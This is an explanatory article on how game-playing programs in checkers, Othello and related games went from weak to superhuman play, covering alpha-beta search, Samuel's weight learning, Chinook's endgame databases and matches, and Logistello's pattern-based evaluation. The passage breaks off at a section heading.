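# How AI went from weak to superhuman play in checkers, backgammon, Othello, shogi, Scrabble and bridge

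## The six games and what counts as crossing the human range

In checkers, Othello, shogi, backgammon, Scrabble and bridge, computer programs began far below good human players and later challenged or overtook the best of them. The oldest of these efforts, in checkers, dates from 1951. Most accounts of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) passes through the range of human skill draw on chess and Go. These six games add varied cases, since some involve dice or hidden cards and programmers used quite different methods for them. Bridge programs improved at card play and bidding at different rates, so a single date for the whole game would obscure this difference.

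### The rules

In checkers (draughts in Britain), each player starts with twelve pieces on the dark squares of an 8×8 board. Pieces move one square diagonally forward and capture by jumping over an enemy piece. A piece that reaches the far side becomes a king and can also move backward. A player who can capture must do so. This rule helps a program a great deal because it often leaves only one legal move to consider and clears the board quickly.

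Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. A new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same color, and all the trapped discs flip over. A player who can't do this passes. The game starts with four discs on the board and none are removed, so it lasts at most 60 moves. Whoever has more discs at the end wins, but a single move can flip so many discs that a program can predict little from the count halfway through.

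Shogi, or Japanese chess, has 40 pieces on a 9×9 board, and the aim is to checkmate the opponent's king. The main difference from chess is that players can use the pieces they capture as their own. Instead of making an ordinary move, a player can drop a captured piece on almost any vacant square. Because captured pieces can return to the board, the game does not simplify toward the end, and a program has a very large number of moves to examine.

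In backgammon, two players race fifteen pieces each in opposite directions around a track of 24 points. The first to take all their pieces off the board wins. Each turn, a roll of two dice determines how far the player's pieces can move. A piece alone on a point is sent back to the start if an opposing piece lands on it.

In Scrabble, players build crossing words on a 15×15 grid. Each holds seven letter tiles and draws replacements from a bag that starts with 100. Players score more for using rare letters, covering marked squares, or playing all seven tiles in one turn. A program can store the entire word list, but the opponent's tiles and future draws are hidden from it.

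Bridge has four players in two partnerships, and each player gets thirteen cards. In each trick, every player plays one card, and the highest card of the suit led wins unless somebody plays a trump. Before play there is an auction, in which a bid is a promise to win some number of the thirteen tricks with a named suit as trumps, or with no trumps. Partners may tell each other about their cards only through their bids, which the opponents also hear. The side that bid highest must then try to win the number of tricks it promised. One of its members, the declarer, plays both hands, with the partner's cards face up on the table.

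### Perfect information, chance and size

Checkers, Othello and shogi involve no chance and are games of perfect information, meaning both players can see the whole position. Backgammon players can also see the whole position, but they don't know the next dice roll. Scrabble has both chance and hidden information. Bridge has no chance after the deal, but each player bids seeing only 13 of the 52 cards.

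Researchers often measure the size of the three perfect-information games by the number of possible positions. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20, according to *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007). The usual figures for Othello and shogi are 10^28 and 10^71, both listed in *Two-Player Perfect Information Games* (Hsu, 2024). The number of legal moves in a typical position matters at least as much for a program, and *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) gives estimates for these games.

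| Game | Chance during play | Hidden from a player | Positions, usual estimate | Typical number of legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | none | nothing | 5 × 10^20 | 3 |
| Othello | none | nothing | 10^28 | 10 |
| Shogi | none | nothing | 10^71 | 92 |
| Backgammon | dice | nothing | 10^20 | varies with the roll |
| Scrabble | tile draws | opponent's tiles | – | – |
| Bridge | none | three hands in the auction, two in the card play | – | – |

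These sizes are rough. Plaat gives checkers only 10^18 positions. Part of the gap may come from differences in what people count. Hsu points out that people who compile these figures often include every possible arrangement, because it is hard to filter out those that no real game could reach. The familiar shogi figure of 10^71 is almost certainly too high. In *High-Precision Estimation of the State-Space Complexity of Shogi*, Ishii and Tanaka (2026) sampled 5 billion random arrangements and searched backward from each to test whether legal play could have produced it. They estimated 6.55 × 10^68 positions, counting mirror images once. Their 2024 estimate was 1.31 × 10^69, under the older definition that counts mirror images separately. Even the upper bound that earlier researchers derived, 6.78 × 10^69, is below 10^71.

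The number of possible positions alone is a poor guide to how hard a game is to play well. Backgammon has about as many positions as checkers, but looking ahead takes far more computation because of the dice. It also matters whether a game shrinks as it goes on. Captured checkers pieces leave the board for good, so programmers can work out the endings completely and store them. Shogi doesn't shrink in this way because players can return captured pieces to the board.

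### The game tree and alpha-beta search

A program that looks ahead explores a game tree. The current position is the root, and each legal move is a branch to a new position, which has branches of its own. One move by one player is a ply, so a move and the reply make two ply. The full tree has many more nodes than the game has positions, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 legal positions, but its nine squares can be filled in up to 362,880 orders. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, estimates that Othello has 10^58 possible games, based on about ten choices per turn over some 58 turns.

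No program can follow such a tree to the end, except near the finish of a game. It stops after some number of ply and applies an evaluation function, a formula or network that scores a position without playing it out. The classic form is a weighted sum,

h = c1 × f1 + c2 × f2 + … + cn × fn,

where each f measures some feature of the position and each c is the weight of that feature. A crude one for checkers might give 100 points for every extra piece and 5 for every extra legal move. With eight pieces against seven, but six legal moves against nine, the score would be 100 − 15 = 85. Such a formula takes no account of a capture that is about to happen on the next ply. Search makes up for that by playing the capture out before scoring.

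To turn the scores into a choice, the program assumes that each side plays its best move. At the player's own turns it takes the highest score among the branches, and at the opponent's turns the lowest. This procedure is minimax. Here is a tree two ply deep, with scores from the point of view of the player to move:

| Player's move | Opponent's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 3 |
| A | A2 | 6 |
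| B | B1 | 2 |
| B | B2 | not examined |

If the player chooses A, the opponent will answer with A1, so A is worth 3. The program then turns to B and finds that the reply B1 holds the player to 2. Since the opponent can choose B1, B is worth at most 2 whatever B2 scores. A is therefore better, and the program can skip B2.

That shortcut is called alpha-beta search, after the two limits it updates as it runs. Alpha is the score the player can already be sure of, and beta is the most the opponent will have to allow. When the two meet, the rest of the branch cannot change the choice of move, so the result is the same as plain minimax would give.

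The saving is small in this tree but much larger in a deep one. If every position has b moves, a full search d ply deep ends in b^d positions. In the best case, alpha-beta search examines only about b^(d/2) of them. To show that a move is good enough, a program has to check all the opponent's replies, but it needs only one good answer to each, so the count grows by a factor of b only on every other ply. The exact best case for an even depth is 2 × b^(d/2) − 1. That is three for the tree above, and 1,999 instead of a million for a six-ply search with ten moves per position. At best, then, a program can look about twice as far ahead for the same work.

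To save work, the program has to try good moves early. If it had started with B in the example, it would have had to look at all four replies. In the worst case, alpha-beta search saves nothing. According to Plaat, strong programs come close to the best case, because the first move they try is the best one in more than 90% of positions.

The number of moves per position still greatly affects the size of the search. If every position had the typical number of moves, a ten-ply search in checkers would have 3^10, or 59,049, final positions, and perfect move ordering would cut these to 485. A ten-ply search in shogi would have about 4 × 10^19, and perfect ordering would still leave 13 billion.

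### Dice, tiles and unseen cards

Chance adds another kind of branching point to the tree. Nobody chooses a dice roll, so neither the highest score nor the lowest is the right one to pass back. The program takes an average instead, and weights each roll by its probability:

value = sum over all rolls of (probability of the roll) × (value of the best play with that roll).

In backgammon, two dice can fall in 21 distinct ways. Each of the six doubles has a chance of 1 in 36, and each of the fifteen other combinations 2 in 36. If every roll allows 20 plays, one turn leads to 21 × 20 = 420 positions, and two turns to 176,400. Alpha-beta search also helps less than in games without dice, because it can seldom rule out a move after a single bad roll when the other twenty may make up for it.

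Averaging over dice rolls also requires the evaluation function's scores to be right in proportion, not just in order. Suppose a safe move leads to a score of 4 whatever the dice do, and a risky move leads to 1 or 6 with equal probability. The averages are 4 and 3.5, so the program chooses the safe move. Squaring all the scores keeps their order but changes the averages to 16 and 18.5, so the program switches to the risky move. The same change would not matter in checkers or shogi, because minimax uses only the order of the scores.

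A program can treat hidden tiles or cards in a similar way, by averaging over the possibilities. A declarer in bridge sees 26 cards, and the other 26 can lie between the two opponents in 10,400,600 ways, so programs have to work from samples. Averaging is also not quite correct here, because the opponents know things that the declarer does not, and their bids and plays reveal some of it. The declarer must also pick one card without knowing which possible deal is the real one.

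### The human range and the time to cross it

The human range in a game runs from a beginner who knows the rules to the best living player. The crossing time is the number of years from when a program first plays at beginner level to when it first plays better than the best human. Superhuman means reliably stronger than the best human, and winning a single game or match is not enough to establish that. Hsu quotes a finer scale for programs, on which "grand master" means beating most human players, "world champion" means equaling the best one, and "over champion", the only level that counts as superhuman here, means being definitely better than the best one.

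The choice of events matters a great deal, as a hypothetical game shows. The first program for the game appears in 1960 and loses to everyone. In 1968 an improved version begins to play evenly with newcomers at a club. A program wins a single game against the world champion in 1985 and a short match in 1992. By 1998, after hundreds of games against all the leading players, it is indisputably stronger than they are.

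| Start of the count | One won game (1985) | A won match (1992) | A clear lead over all humans (1998) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program (1960) | 25 years | 32 years | 38 years |
| First beginner-level play (1968) | 17 years | 24 years | 30 years |

The history is the same in every cell, and the answer runs from 17 years to 38. By the definitions above it is 30.

Real cases vary in the same way. For Go, Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) puts the same progress at twenty years if one starts from programs weaker than heavily handicapped children, or six months if one starts from programs that had never won a game against a professional. For chess, the length depends on the end point. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but no program's rating passed the highest human rating until 2006. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross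 the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses the later date, which gives 49 years from 1957 instead of 40.

Matches need a strict standard because the weaker player can win a short one. In a game without draws, a program that wins only 40% of its games against the champion will still win a best-of-five match about 32% of the time. Over 101 games, its chance of coming out ahead drops to about 2%. Even a formal title can rest on thin evidence. In checkers, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates superhuman play to 1994, when the champion withdrew through illness after six draws with the program Chinook. Six draws suggest that the two players were about equally strong. Schaeffer, who led the Chinook project, and his colleagues date Chinook's clear superiority over all humans to 1996.

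The start of the crossing is often harder to date than the end, because programmers prefer to test their programs against experts and rarely record results against novices. For this reason, *AI Performance on Human Tasks* uses the first "better than average" poker program as its lower mark. For checkers, AI Impacts had to rely on a 1956 television demonstration and the rise in IBM's share price that reportedly followed. It warns that its data, mostly from Wikipedia, are somewhat unreliable.

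The bottom of the range is also debatable. A beginner is weak mainly for lack of practice. If the range began with an ordinary person who had trained for years, it would be much narrower, and programs would have crossed it in less time. The top is not fixed either. AI Impacts notes that the best chess players now learn from programs, so the highest human rating is probably higher than it would be without them.

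## Deep search and endgame databases in checkers

Christopher Strachey, a British schoolteacher, wrote a checkers program in his spare time and finished it in February 1951. It first ran that July on the Pilot ACE computer at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, according to the Wikipedia account that AI Impacts quotes, and Strachey soon adapted it for the Manchester Mark 1. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote the better-known program of the period. He added learning to a basic design that he described in a 1959 article as quite similar to Strachey's.

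### How Samuel's program adjusted its weights

Samuel's program looked at least three ply ahead, and deeper wherever a capture was pending, up to a limit of 20 ply. Its evaluation function was a weighted sum. Samuel fixed the most important term, the advantage in pieces, and made a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces. He also supplied 38 other features. The program used 16 at a time and set their weights itself.

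It did this by comparing two scores. A score from looking ahead is usually more reliable than one from applying the formula directly to the board, so a gap between them suggests an error in the formula. At each turn, the program took the score from its current search and subtracted the score the formula alone had given at its previous turn. Samuel called the difference delta. If delta was positive, the formula had scored the position too low, and the features that had counted in the program's favor probably needed more weight.

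For each feature, the program kept a running measure of how often its contribution had the same sign as delta:

new C = old C + (s − old C) / N,

where s is +1 if the signs agreed and −1 if they did not. N began at 16 and never rose above 256, so one move could not change C very much, and recent moves counted for more than old ones. The feature with the largest C got the maximum weight. The program then scaled the others in powers of two: if one feature's C was at least n times another's but less than n + 1 times, its weight was 2^n times as large. Values of 0.7 and 0.2, for example, have a ratio of 3.5, so the weights would be 8 to 1. A negative C reversed the sign of the weight.

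After every move, the feature with the smallest C received a mark. Once a feature had eight marks, it moved to the bottom of the reserve list, and the feature at the top of that list replaced it.

Samuel got the best results from self-play when he split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same formula for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from weights that small adjustments could not improve. Samuel reported that a program could learn to beat the person who wrote it in 8 or 10 hours of play, a modest standard because he later described himself as not a very good player.

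Samuel also tried plain memorization, having the program store positions from its games with the scores its searches had given them. When a three-ply search ended at a stored position whose score came from another three-ply search, the result was as good as a six-ply search. With about 53,000 stored positions, this version played openings and many endings well but improved little in the middle of the game. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

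A weighted sum is limited because each feature counts the same whatever the others are. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel replaced the sum with "signature tables", which gave a value to each combination of several features. The program learned from published master games. Alpha-beta search and better move ordering cut the number of moves it effectively had to consider per position from about 6 to 2.6. Samuel wrote that it still could not outplay masters.

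### The games against Robert Nealey

By then many people believed it had already done so. In 1961, the editors of an anthology on artificial intelligence had asked Samuel for the program's best game, and he decided to find it a strong opponent. He chose Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut, and the program beat him in a single game in 1962. IBM's *Research News* called Nealey a former state champion and one of the nation's foremost players.

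Schaeffer disputes both descriptions of Nealey in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. Nealey called himself a master, but he had apparently made his name against local players and did not enter the U.S. championship or other leading events. He did not win the Connecticut title until 1966, and no recognized master had ever won it.

The game was also poorly played. When Schaeffer checked it with Chinook, the position was a draw until Nealey's 16th move, when he moved the last piece guarding his back row and gave the program a free king. An 11-ply search is enough to find the forced loss. On its 25th move the program made a blunder that would have let Nealey draw, but he missed the chance. Samuel's published notes describe that blunder as a master stroke.

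Later accounts give the date as either 1962 or 1963, probably because there were two contests. The year after the first game, IBM arranged a rematch of six simultaneous games by mail, and Nealey typed his moves on postcards. The rematch lasted more than five months, and Nealey won one game and drew the other five.

The rematch did little to correct the impression left by the first game. In 1979 *Omni* magazine told readers that computers had become unbeatable at checkers several years earlier. When Schaeffer asked in 1992 why Canada's main science funding agency had turned down his checkers project, one of its members replied, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" IBM is now more careful and calls Nealey a self-described master in *The games that helped AI evolve*.

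Results against the best players were much worse. Samuel reported that the world champion, Walter Hellman, won all four games he played against the program by mail in 1965 and drew one hurried game in person. Schaeffer writes that the next year the program played four games each against Hellman and his challenger, Derek Oldbury, and lost all eight. The two accounts may describe different events or the same one.

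### The Duke program

Most researchers moved on to chess. The main exceptions in the 1970s were Eric Jensen, Tom Truscott and Bruce Wright, who wrote a checkers program at Duke University. On May 7, 1977, it played two simultaneous games against a 1970 version of Samuel's program, by then at Stanford, with people relaying the moves by telephone. In *The Duke vs Stanford Computer-to-Computer Checker Match*, Samuel (1977) wrote that the Duke program seemed to have winning chances in both games when time ran out, but that one might still have been a draw. He had cut his own program's thinking time from five minutes a move to about 22 seconds. Truscott later remembered the match as an easy win for Duke.

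The Duke program's strength is hard to judge. In *Why can't a machine be World's Checkers Champ?* (Trissel, 1985), an online discussion, Truscott reported that it won one game, drew two and lost two in 1977 against Elbert Lowder, whom he ranked about second in the world. The program had no opening book, and its programmers knew only the rules of the game. In 1980 *Scientific American* published its two main programmers' estimate that it was about the tenth-strongest player in the world. But Truscott also quoted W. B. Grandjean, who had written in the American Checker Federation's bulletin in 1977 that several thousand average Class B players could beat it. Five games are too few to establish the program's strength, but they suggest that Grandjean was too harsh, since a program that weak should rarely take two points out of five from a leading grandmaster.

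Samuel expected that a checkers program would one day beat every opponent, but he wrongly believed it would need some form of machine learning to do so.

### Chinook's search and evaluation

Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began work on Chinook in 1989. The program's four main parts were a search, an evaluation function, a set of endgame databases and a library of openings.

The program used alpha-beta search, split among several processors. In 1992 it searched at least 19 ply ahead on average, and much further along lines that seemed important. For the 1994 matches the team had twice as many processors, each five times as fast, which added at least two ply.

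By then, extra depth was bringing little improvement. When the team played versions of Chinook against each other at different depths, the benefit of searching further shrank as the searches got deeper. Fierz (2003), in *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, pointed out that these matches lasted only 40 games. He recalled the margin of error as 5 or 6 percentage points, too wide for the result to be statistically significant. But he found the same thing in much longer matches with his own checkers program. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) summarizes earlier experiments in which chess programs behaved differently. A program searching one ply deeper than an otherwise identical opponent scored about 80% of the points, and this advantage did not fall with depth.

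Chinook still could not see everything that mattered. In a 1990 exhibition game, after Chinook's tenth move, the world champion Marion Tinsley said, "You're going to regret that." The program's 20-ply search showed it ahead, but it lost. Schaeffer (1996), in *Marion Tinsley*, estimated that it would have needed to search 60 ply to see that the move was a mistake. No realistic increase in computer speed would have closed that gap, so the team tried to improve the program's knowledge.

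They started by looking for positions that the evaluation function got badly wrong. About half of these errors came from one tactic, the two-for-one shot, in which a player gives up one piece and then captures two with a double jump. Writing a rule for one example of the shot was easy, but a general rule was very hard to write because it had to take account of 28 of the 32 playable squares. A small search at every position would have found the shots but taken too long, since most positions don't contain one.

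The team solved this by searching in advance. They reduced the relevant features of a position to 8 million possible patterns, ran a search on each, and stored a single bit to record whether the shot worked, which made a table of one megabyte. During a game, Chinook looked up the pattern before scoring a position. If the bit was set, it searched further instead of just adding a piece to the score, because the opponent might have a shot in reply. Together with simple rules for two other tactics, these tables cut major evaluation errors by about 75%.

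The evaluation function was still a weighted sum, like Samuel's in 1959, with about two dozen main components. The team tried to set the weights automatically with linear equations, neural networks and genetic algorithms, but none of these worked as well as adjusting the weights by hand, which they said they never wanted to do again. Testing between 1992 and 1994 uncovered glaring errors in the code. Such errors can survive for years because minimax discards most of the scores it computes, so a wrong score usually doesn't affect the chosen move.

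### Endgame databases and retrograde analysis

The databases did not have this problem, at least in principle, because they held exact results instead of estimates. The team built them by retrograde analysis, which means working backward from finished games. Propp (1997), in *Chinook*, describes the method, which for a given set of pieces goes as follows:

1. List every possible position, including whose turn it is.
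2. Mark as lost every position in which the player to move has no legal move.
3. Mark as won every position with at least one move that leaves the opponent in a lost position.
4. Mark as lost every position in which all moves leave the opponent in a won position.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes. Every position still unmarked is a draw.

Here is an example with six positions. Each result is for the player whose turn it is.

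| Position | Legal moves lead to | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | nowhere | lost | no legal move |
| B | A, E | won | can leave the opponent in A |
| C | B | lost | the only move gives the opponent a win |
| D | C, F | won | can leave the opponent in C |
| E | B, F | draw | B loses, and F never gets a mark |
| F | E | draw | E never gets a mark |

Positions E and F are draws because the players can go back and forth between them forever, and neither can do better by leaving. A forward search from E would never reach the end of this line.

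A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the team computed the small databases first and looked up their results when building the larger ones. They had all positions with up to four pieces in 1989 and up to six in 1990. For the 1992 match, Chinook had all positions with up to seven pieces and about 40% of the 111 billion positions with four pieces on each side. By 1994 the four-against-four set was complete, which brought the total to 148 billion. *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases* gives the size of the full eight-piece collection as about 444 billion positions. The collection fitted into 6 gigabytes, or roughly nine positions per bit, partly because a position's place in the list identified it, so the files did not have to store the positions themselves.

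These tables affected play long before the endgame. A search that started with most of the pieces still on the board could follow a series of captures down to eight pieces and return an exact result. In most games, Chinook could work out the final result, usually a draw, within the first ten moves.

That created a new difficulty, because a program that scores all draws equally does not favor the ones that are harder for the opponent. The team therefore had Chinook run a shorter search with the databases switched off to estimate how promising each drawn position was. Chinook then gave the draw a score between −1/10 and +1/3 of a piece, so it would choose a draw in which the opponent could easily go wrong instead of a position where it had a tiny advantage. In a test match in April 1994, Chinook won three games against Oldbury that it had already calculated to be draws.

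Some of the databases Chinook used in the 1992 match contained errors. In the first game, Chinook's evaluation at one point put it more than half a piece behind. It was still about a third of a piece behind when its search found a way into a drawn ending of three kings and a checker against two kings and two checkers. Schaeffer credited the database with perhaps saving the game. Afterward, the team found the errors and realized that the result had depended on wrong values and that Chinook had been lucky not to lose.

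### The opening library

In tournament checkers, officials draw the first three moves at random from 144 approved sequences, and the opponents play each opening twice, once from each side. Players therefore have to know a large published literature, much of which contains mistakes. Opening knowledge was Chinook's weakest area in 1992.

To improve Chinook's opening library, Schaeffer traded the six-piece databases to Martin Bryant for the much bigger opening library of Bryant's program, Colossus. Chinook then spent several months checking each position in Bryant's library with searches of at least 19 ply, and the team corrected several hundred of them. The same searches found more than 2,000 possible surprise moves, which checkers players call cooks. After checking these by hand, the team kept eight that gave real winning chances and about 30 that led to a draw but might lead Tinsley into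 a mistake.

### The matches

Tinsley first won the world title in 1955 and, by Schaeffer's count, lost only seven games in the last 45 years of his life, two of them to Chinook.

In 1990 Chinook finished second to Tinsley in the U.S. championship without losing a game. This would normally have earned it a match for the world title, but the American Checker Federation and the English Draughts Association refused to sanction one because they did not want a computer to compete for a human title. They wanted Tinsley to defend the title against Oldbury instead. Tinsley was bored with human opponents, who mostly played for draws against him, and preferred to face Chinook. He resigned his title and agreed to the match anyway. Schaeffer's essay on Tinsley dates the resignation to 1992, but 1991 fits better because Schaeffer's *Man Versus Machine* dates the match contract to October 1991. The federations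 then created a separate man-machine world championship. Oldbury became the human champion, and Tinsley became champion emeritus.

| Event | Opponent | Chinook's wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. championship, 1990 | Tinsley | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Exhibition, December 1990 | Tinsley | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| London, August 1992 | Tinsley | 2 | 4 | 33 |
| Test match, April 1994 | Oldbury | 3 | 0 | 9 |
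| Exhibition, July 1994 | Lafferty | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| U.S. championship, 1994 | Tinsley | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Boston, August 1994 | Tinsley | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Boston, August 1994 | Lafferty | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Petal, Mississippi, January 1995 | Lafferty | 1 | 0 | 31 |

Before the London match, Schaeffer expected to lose by 4–0 or 5–1. Tinsley won game 5 after Chinook followed a faulty line from a published manual, but missed a win in game 7. Chinook then won games 8 and 14 to take the lead. In game 18 the computer froze in a drawn position, and the team had to forfeit. Sports Illustrated's *A Checkered Career* reports that Tinsley had been sleeping badly and was exhausted during the first week. He recovered and won games 25 and 39. Chinook lost three games through opening mistakes and one by forfeit.

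The rematch in Boston was scheduled for 20 games. The first six were drawn, though Tinsley had to find the only saving move in game 2. On August 18, he resigned the match and the title because he felt ill. Doctors diagnosed cancer the following week, and he died in April 1995. The organizers brought in Don Lafferty, whom Schaeffer's team considered the second-best human player, to challenge for the title. That match was drawn, so Chinook remained champion. Chinook won the 1995 rematch by one game, the 31st of 32.

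### Was Chinook superhuman in 1994?

The title did not show that Chinook was better than Tinsley. In their 67 games across the events in the table, Tinsley won five, including the forfeit, and Chinook won two. Their ten games in 1994 were all draws, which reveals very little. Even in London, where both sides won games, 85% of the games were draws, and at that rate ten in a row would happen almost one time in five.

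Chinook's results against everyone else are stronger evidence. It lost 7 of 99 tournament and match games in 1992, but only 1 of 196 in 1994 and 1995. Of those 196 games, 44 were against other programs, so its record against humans was one loss in 152. That loss was to Lafferty in Boston, and the team traced it to a programming error in which somebody had typed "and" instead of "or". The loss still counts, because a program's bugs are part of how well it plays.

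Avoiding defeat also doesn't show that a player is reliably stronger, especially in a game with so many draws. Chinook played 70 games against Lafferty over three matches, winning two, losing one and drawing 67, which gave it 50.7% of the points. Lafferty was a cautious player, and the team admitted that in the 1995 match they cared more about not losing than about winning. But a difference in strength can still show despite many draws. In 1989 Tinsley beat his world title challenger, Paul Davis, by nine wins to none with 23 draws, according to Propp. Chinook had comparable results against Oldbury, in the 1994 test match, and against Ron King, with seven wins, no losses and nine draws.

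By early 1996 Chinook also topped the American Checker Federation's ratings, with 2712 points against 2632 for King, 2631 for Asa Long and 2625 for Lafferty. Tinsley, who had died in 1995, was no longer on the list. A player rated 80 points above an opponent should score about 60% against them. Chinook was rated 87 points above Lafferty, but its results against him were well below that level.

For these reasons, 1994 is too early a date for superhuman play, and the case for 1996 is better. Chinook finished "miles ahead" of the strongest human players in that year's U.S. championship, according to the University of Alberta's *Project Milestones*, and the team retired it after concluding that it was much stronger than any human. This is the developers' judgment, but it agrees with the rating list and with the steady improvement in Chinook's record. However, part of the change came from weaker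 human opposition, since the best living player in 1996 was weaker than the best in 1994, and Chinook never had the chance to show that it could beat Tinsley in a full match.

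## Evaluation learned from finished games in Othello

In August 1997 the Othello world champion, Takeshi Murakami, played six games against Logistello, a program by Michael Buro, and lost all of them. While the team behind the checkers program Chinook had set about two dozen evaluation weights by hand, Logistello used more than a million, which a computer had fitted to positions from finished games.

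### Why people find Othello hard

Beginners usually try to have as many discs as possible, which is a poor plan until the last few moves. *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* (Rosenbloom, 1981) describes an extreme case from a game between Rosenbloom's program, IAGO, and another called The Moor. After 30 moves The Moor led by 32 discs to 2, but it lost 51–13. IAGO could still flip The Moor's discs back, and The Moor had so few legal moves that IAGO could force it into bad ones.

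Looking ahead is also difficult because, as Murakami (2000) points out in *Othello*, one move can flip as many as 18 discs, in up to eight directions. A chess or shogi move changes only a couple of squares, so the next position is much easier to picture. Murakami put the human limit at about 10 to 15 ply, and only along the few lines that look promising. Even the last moves are hard. In a game at the 1996 world championship, David Shaman, a former champion, had five empty squares left and four legal moves, of which one won, two drew and one lost. He thought for several minutes and picked a move that drew.

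The endgame is the easiest part of Othello for a program, which can flip discs almost instantly. A player never has more legal moves than there are empty squares, so the search tree gets narrower as well as shorter as the board fills. Buro reports in *LOGISTELLO* that, in games with 30 minutes a side, the program could determine the winner with 22 to 26 squares still empty, and the exact score one or two ply later. A human with a won position at that stage still had to find about a dozen good moves in a row. Exact search also replaced endgame databases, which don't suit a game whose pieces all stay on the board.

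### The Moor, IAGO and BILL

In June 1980 the world champion, Hiroshi Inoue, and the U.S. champion, Jonathan Cerf, played in a tournament at Northwestern University against six programs. One was an early version of IAGO, which gave each square a fixed value and added up the values of the squares each side held. Most novice programmers try this method first. Corners had high values because neither player can flip a disc there.

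IAGO lost to both humans. Inoue beat it 43–21 by leaving it without a legal move and then making six moves in a row. But Rosenbloom notes that each human also lost to a program at the tournament. The Moor, written by David Levy and colleagues, won a game against Inoue that year.

Rosenbloom then rebuilt IAGO's evaluation around two ideas, stability and mobility. A stable disc can never be flipped again. Corner discs are always stable, and they can make their neighbors stable too. Mobility is a player's freedom to choose among moves. IAGO counted current legal moves and estimated future ones. A disc next to an empty square, for instance, is a liability because the opponent may later be able to move there and flip it.

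IAGO searched 6.3 ply ahead on average, but would have reached only 4 with plain minimax. However, search depth had not determined the results of the 1980 tournament. The two worst programs searched 7 or 8 ply, while the better ones searched only 4 or 5.

In January 1981 the new IAGO won all eight of its games at a tournament in Santa Cruz with 20 programs and no humans. Cerf, by then world champion, judged from the programs' games against each other that the top ones were "equal (if not superior) to the best human players." Rosenbloom had some further evidence from the 1980 world championship, in which Takuya Mimura lost the second game to Cerf 43–21. When IAGO continued that game from the position after 38 moves, Mimura's side won 34–30. This suggests that Mimura missed a win but doesn't prove it, since IAGO may not have found the best moves for Cerf's side.

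Kai-Fu Lee and Sanjoy Mahajan of Carnegie Mellon University made two advances with their program BILL. The first was a faster way to measure mobility, the number of legal moves a player has. *Keyano Unplugged* (Brockington, 1997) explains that BILL looked up mobility in tables computed in advance for every row, column and diagonal. The total was slightly inaccurate because a move that flipped discs in two directions was counted twice, but using the tables was much faster than generating the moves.

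The second advance was to let the program learn how to combine its features. Lee and Mahajan took positions from finished games and split them into two groups, according to whether the player to move went on to win or lose. For each group they computed the average of every feature and how the features varied together. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a new position belongs to the winning group. If both groups are equally common, it is

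P(win) = p(features | won) / [p(features | won) + p(features | lost)].

As a made-up example with one feature, suppose that eventual winners averaged 2 more legal moves than their opponents, that eventual losers averaged 2 fewer, and that the difference is normally distributed in both groups with a standard deviation of 4. A player with 3 more moves than the opponent then has a 68% chance of winning. With several features, the method also accounts for overlap between them, so if two features nearly always rise together, the second adds little to the estimate.

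By 1990 BILL had also beaten Brian Rose, the highest-rated American player, by 56–8. This is a huge margin, but it was one game.

### Logistello's pattern tables

Buro began his experiments in 1991, and Logistello won its first tournament in 1993. Its final evaluation function, which dates from 1997, did not use a list of concepts such as mobility. It added up table entries for small parts of the board, or patterns. Each square can be white, empty or black, so a pattern of n squares has 3^n possible arrangements. Buro (2000), in *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning*, lists these patterns:

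| Pattern | Squares | Possible arrangements | Places on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonals of 4, 5, 6 and 7 squares | 4–7 | 81 to 2,187 | 4 for each length |
| Long diagonal | 8 | 6,561 | 2 |
| Second, third and fourth lines from an edge | 8 | 6,561 | 4 for each line |
| Edge, plus the 2 squares diagonally inside its corners | 10 | 59,049 | 4 |
| 2×5 block in a corner | 10 | 59,049 | 8 |
| 3×3 block in a corner | 9 | 19,683 | 4 |

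To find the right entry, the program reads the squares as a number in base 3, with white as 0, empty as 1 and black as 2. A four-square diagonal with white, empty, black and black becomes 0 × 27 + 1 × 9 + 2 × 3 + 2 = 17, so the program takes entry 17 from that diagonal's table. The score for the whole board is the sum of the entries for all 46 places, plus one number that depends on whether the count of empty squares is odd or even, because moving last is an advantage.

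The value of a corner disc can change during the game, so Logistello had separate tables for 13 stages, defined by the number of discs on the board. Mirror-image patterns shared entries, which left about 1.2 million weights to set.

Buro set them by linear regression. He had the program play itself and collected several million positions from the games. Each one had a label r, which was either the exact result with best play or an approximation of it. The regression then chose the weights that made the total squared error as small as possible:

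E = sum over all positions of (r − score)².

Some arrangements appeared too rarely in the training positions to give a reliable weight, so Buro used each one's count to help decide which to include.

An earlier version of Logistello used the same patterns but estimated the value of each arrangement separately, which causes double counting. If a corner disc is worth 10 discs and belongs to two patterns, separate estimates credit each pattern with the full 10, for a total of 20. Regression sets the weights together, so they add up to 10. When the two versions searched equally far ahead, the old one won only 26% to 35% of the time. It had to search about two ply deeper to keep up, which would have required a computer roughly ten times as fast.

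The new version did better even though Buro had removed the separate mobility features. The regression picked up the same information from the rows, columns and diagonals. Othello may have suited automatic weight-setting better than checkers did, because small patterns capture most of what matters in a position and a program can produce as many labeled positions as the regression needs.

### A book that extends itself

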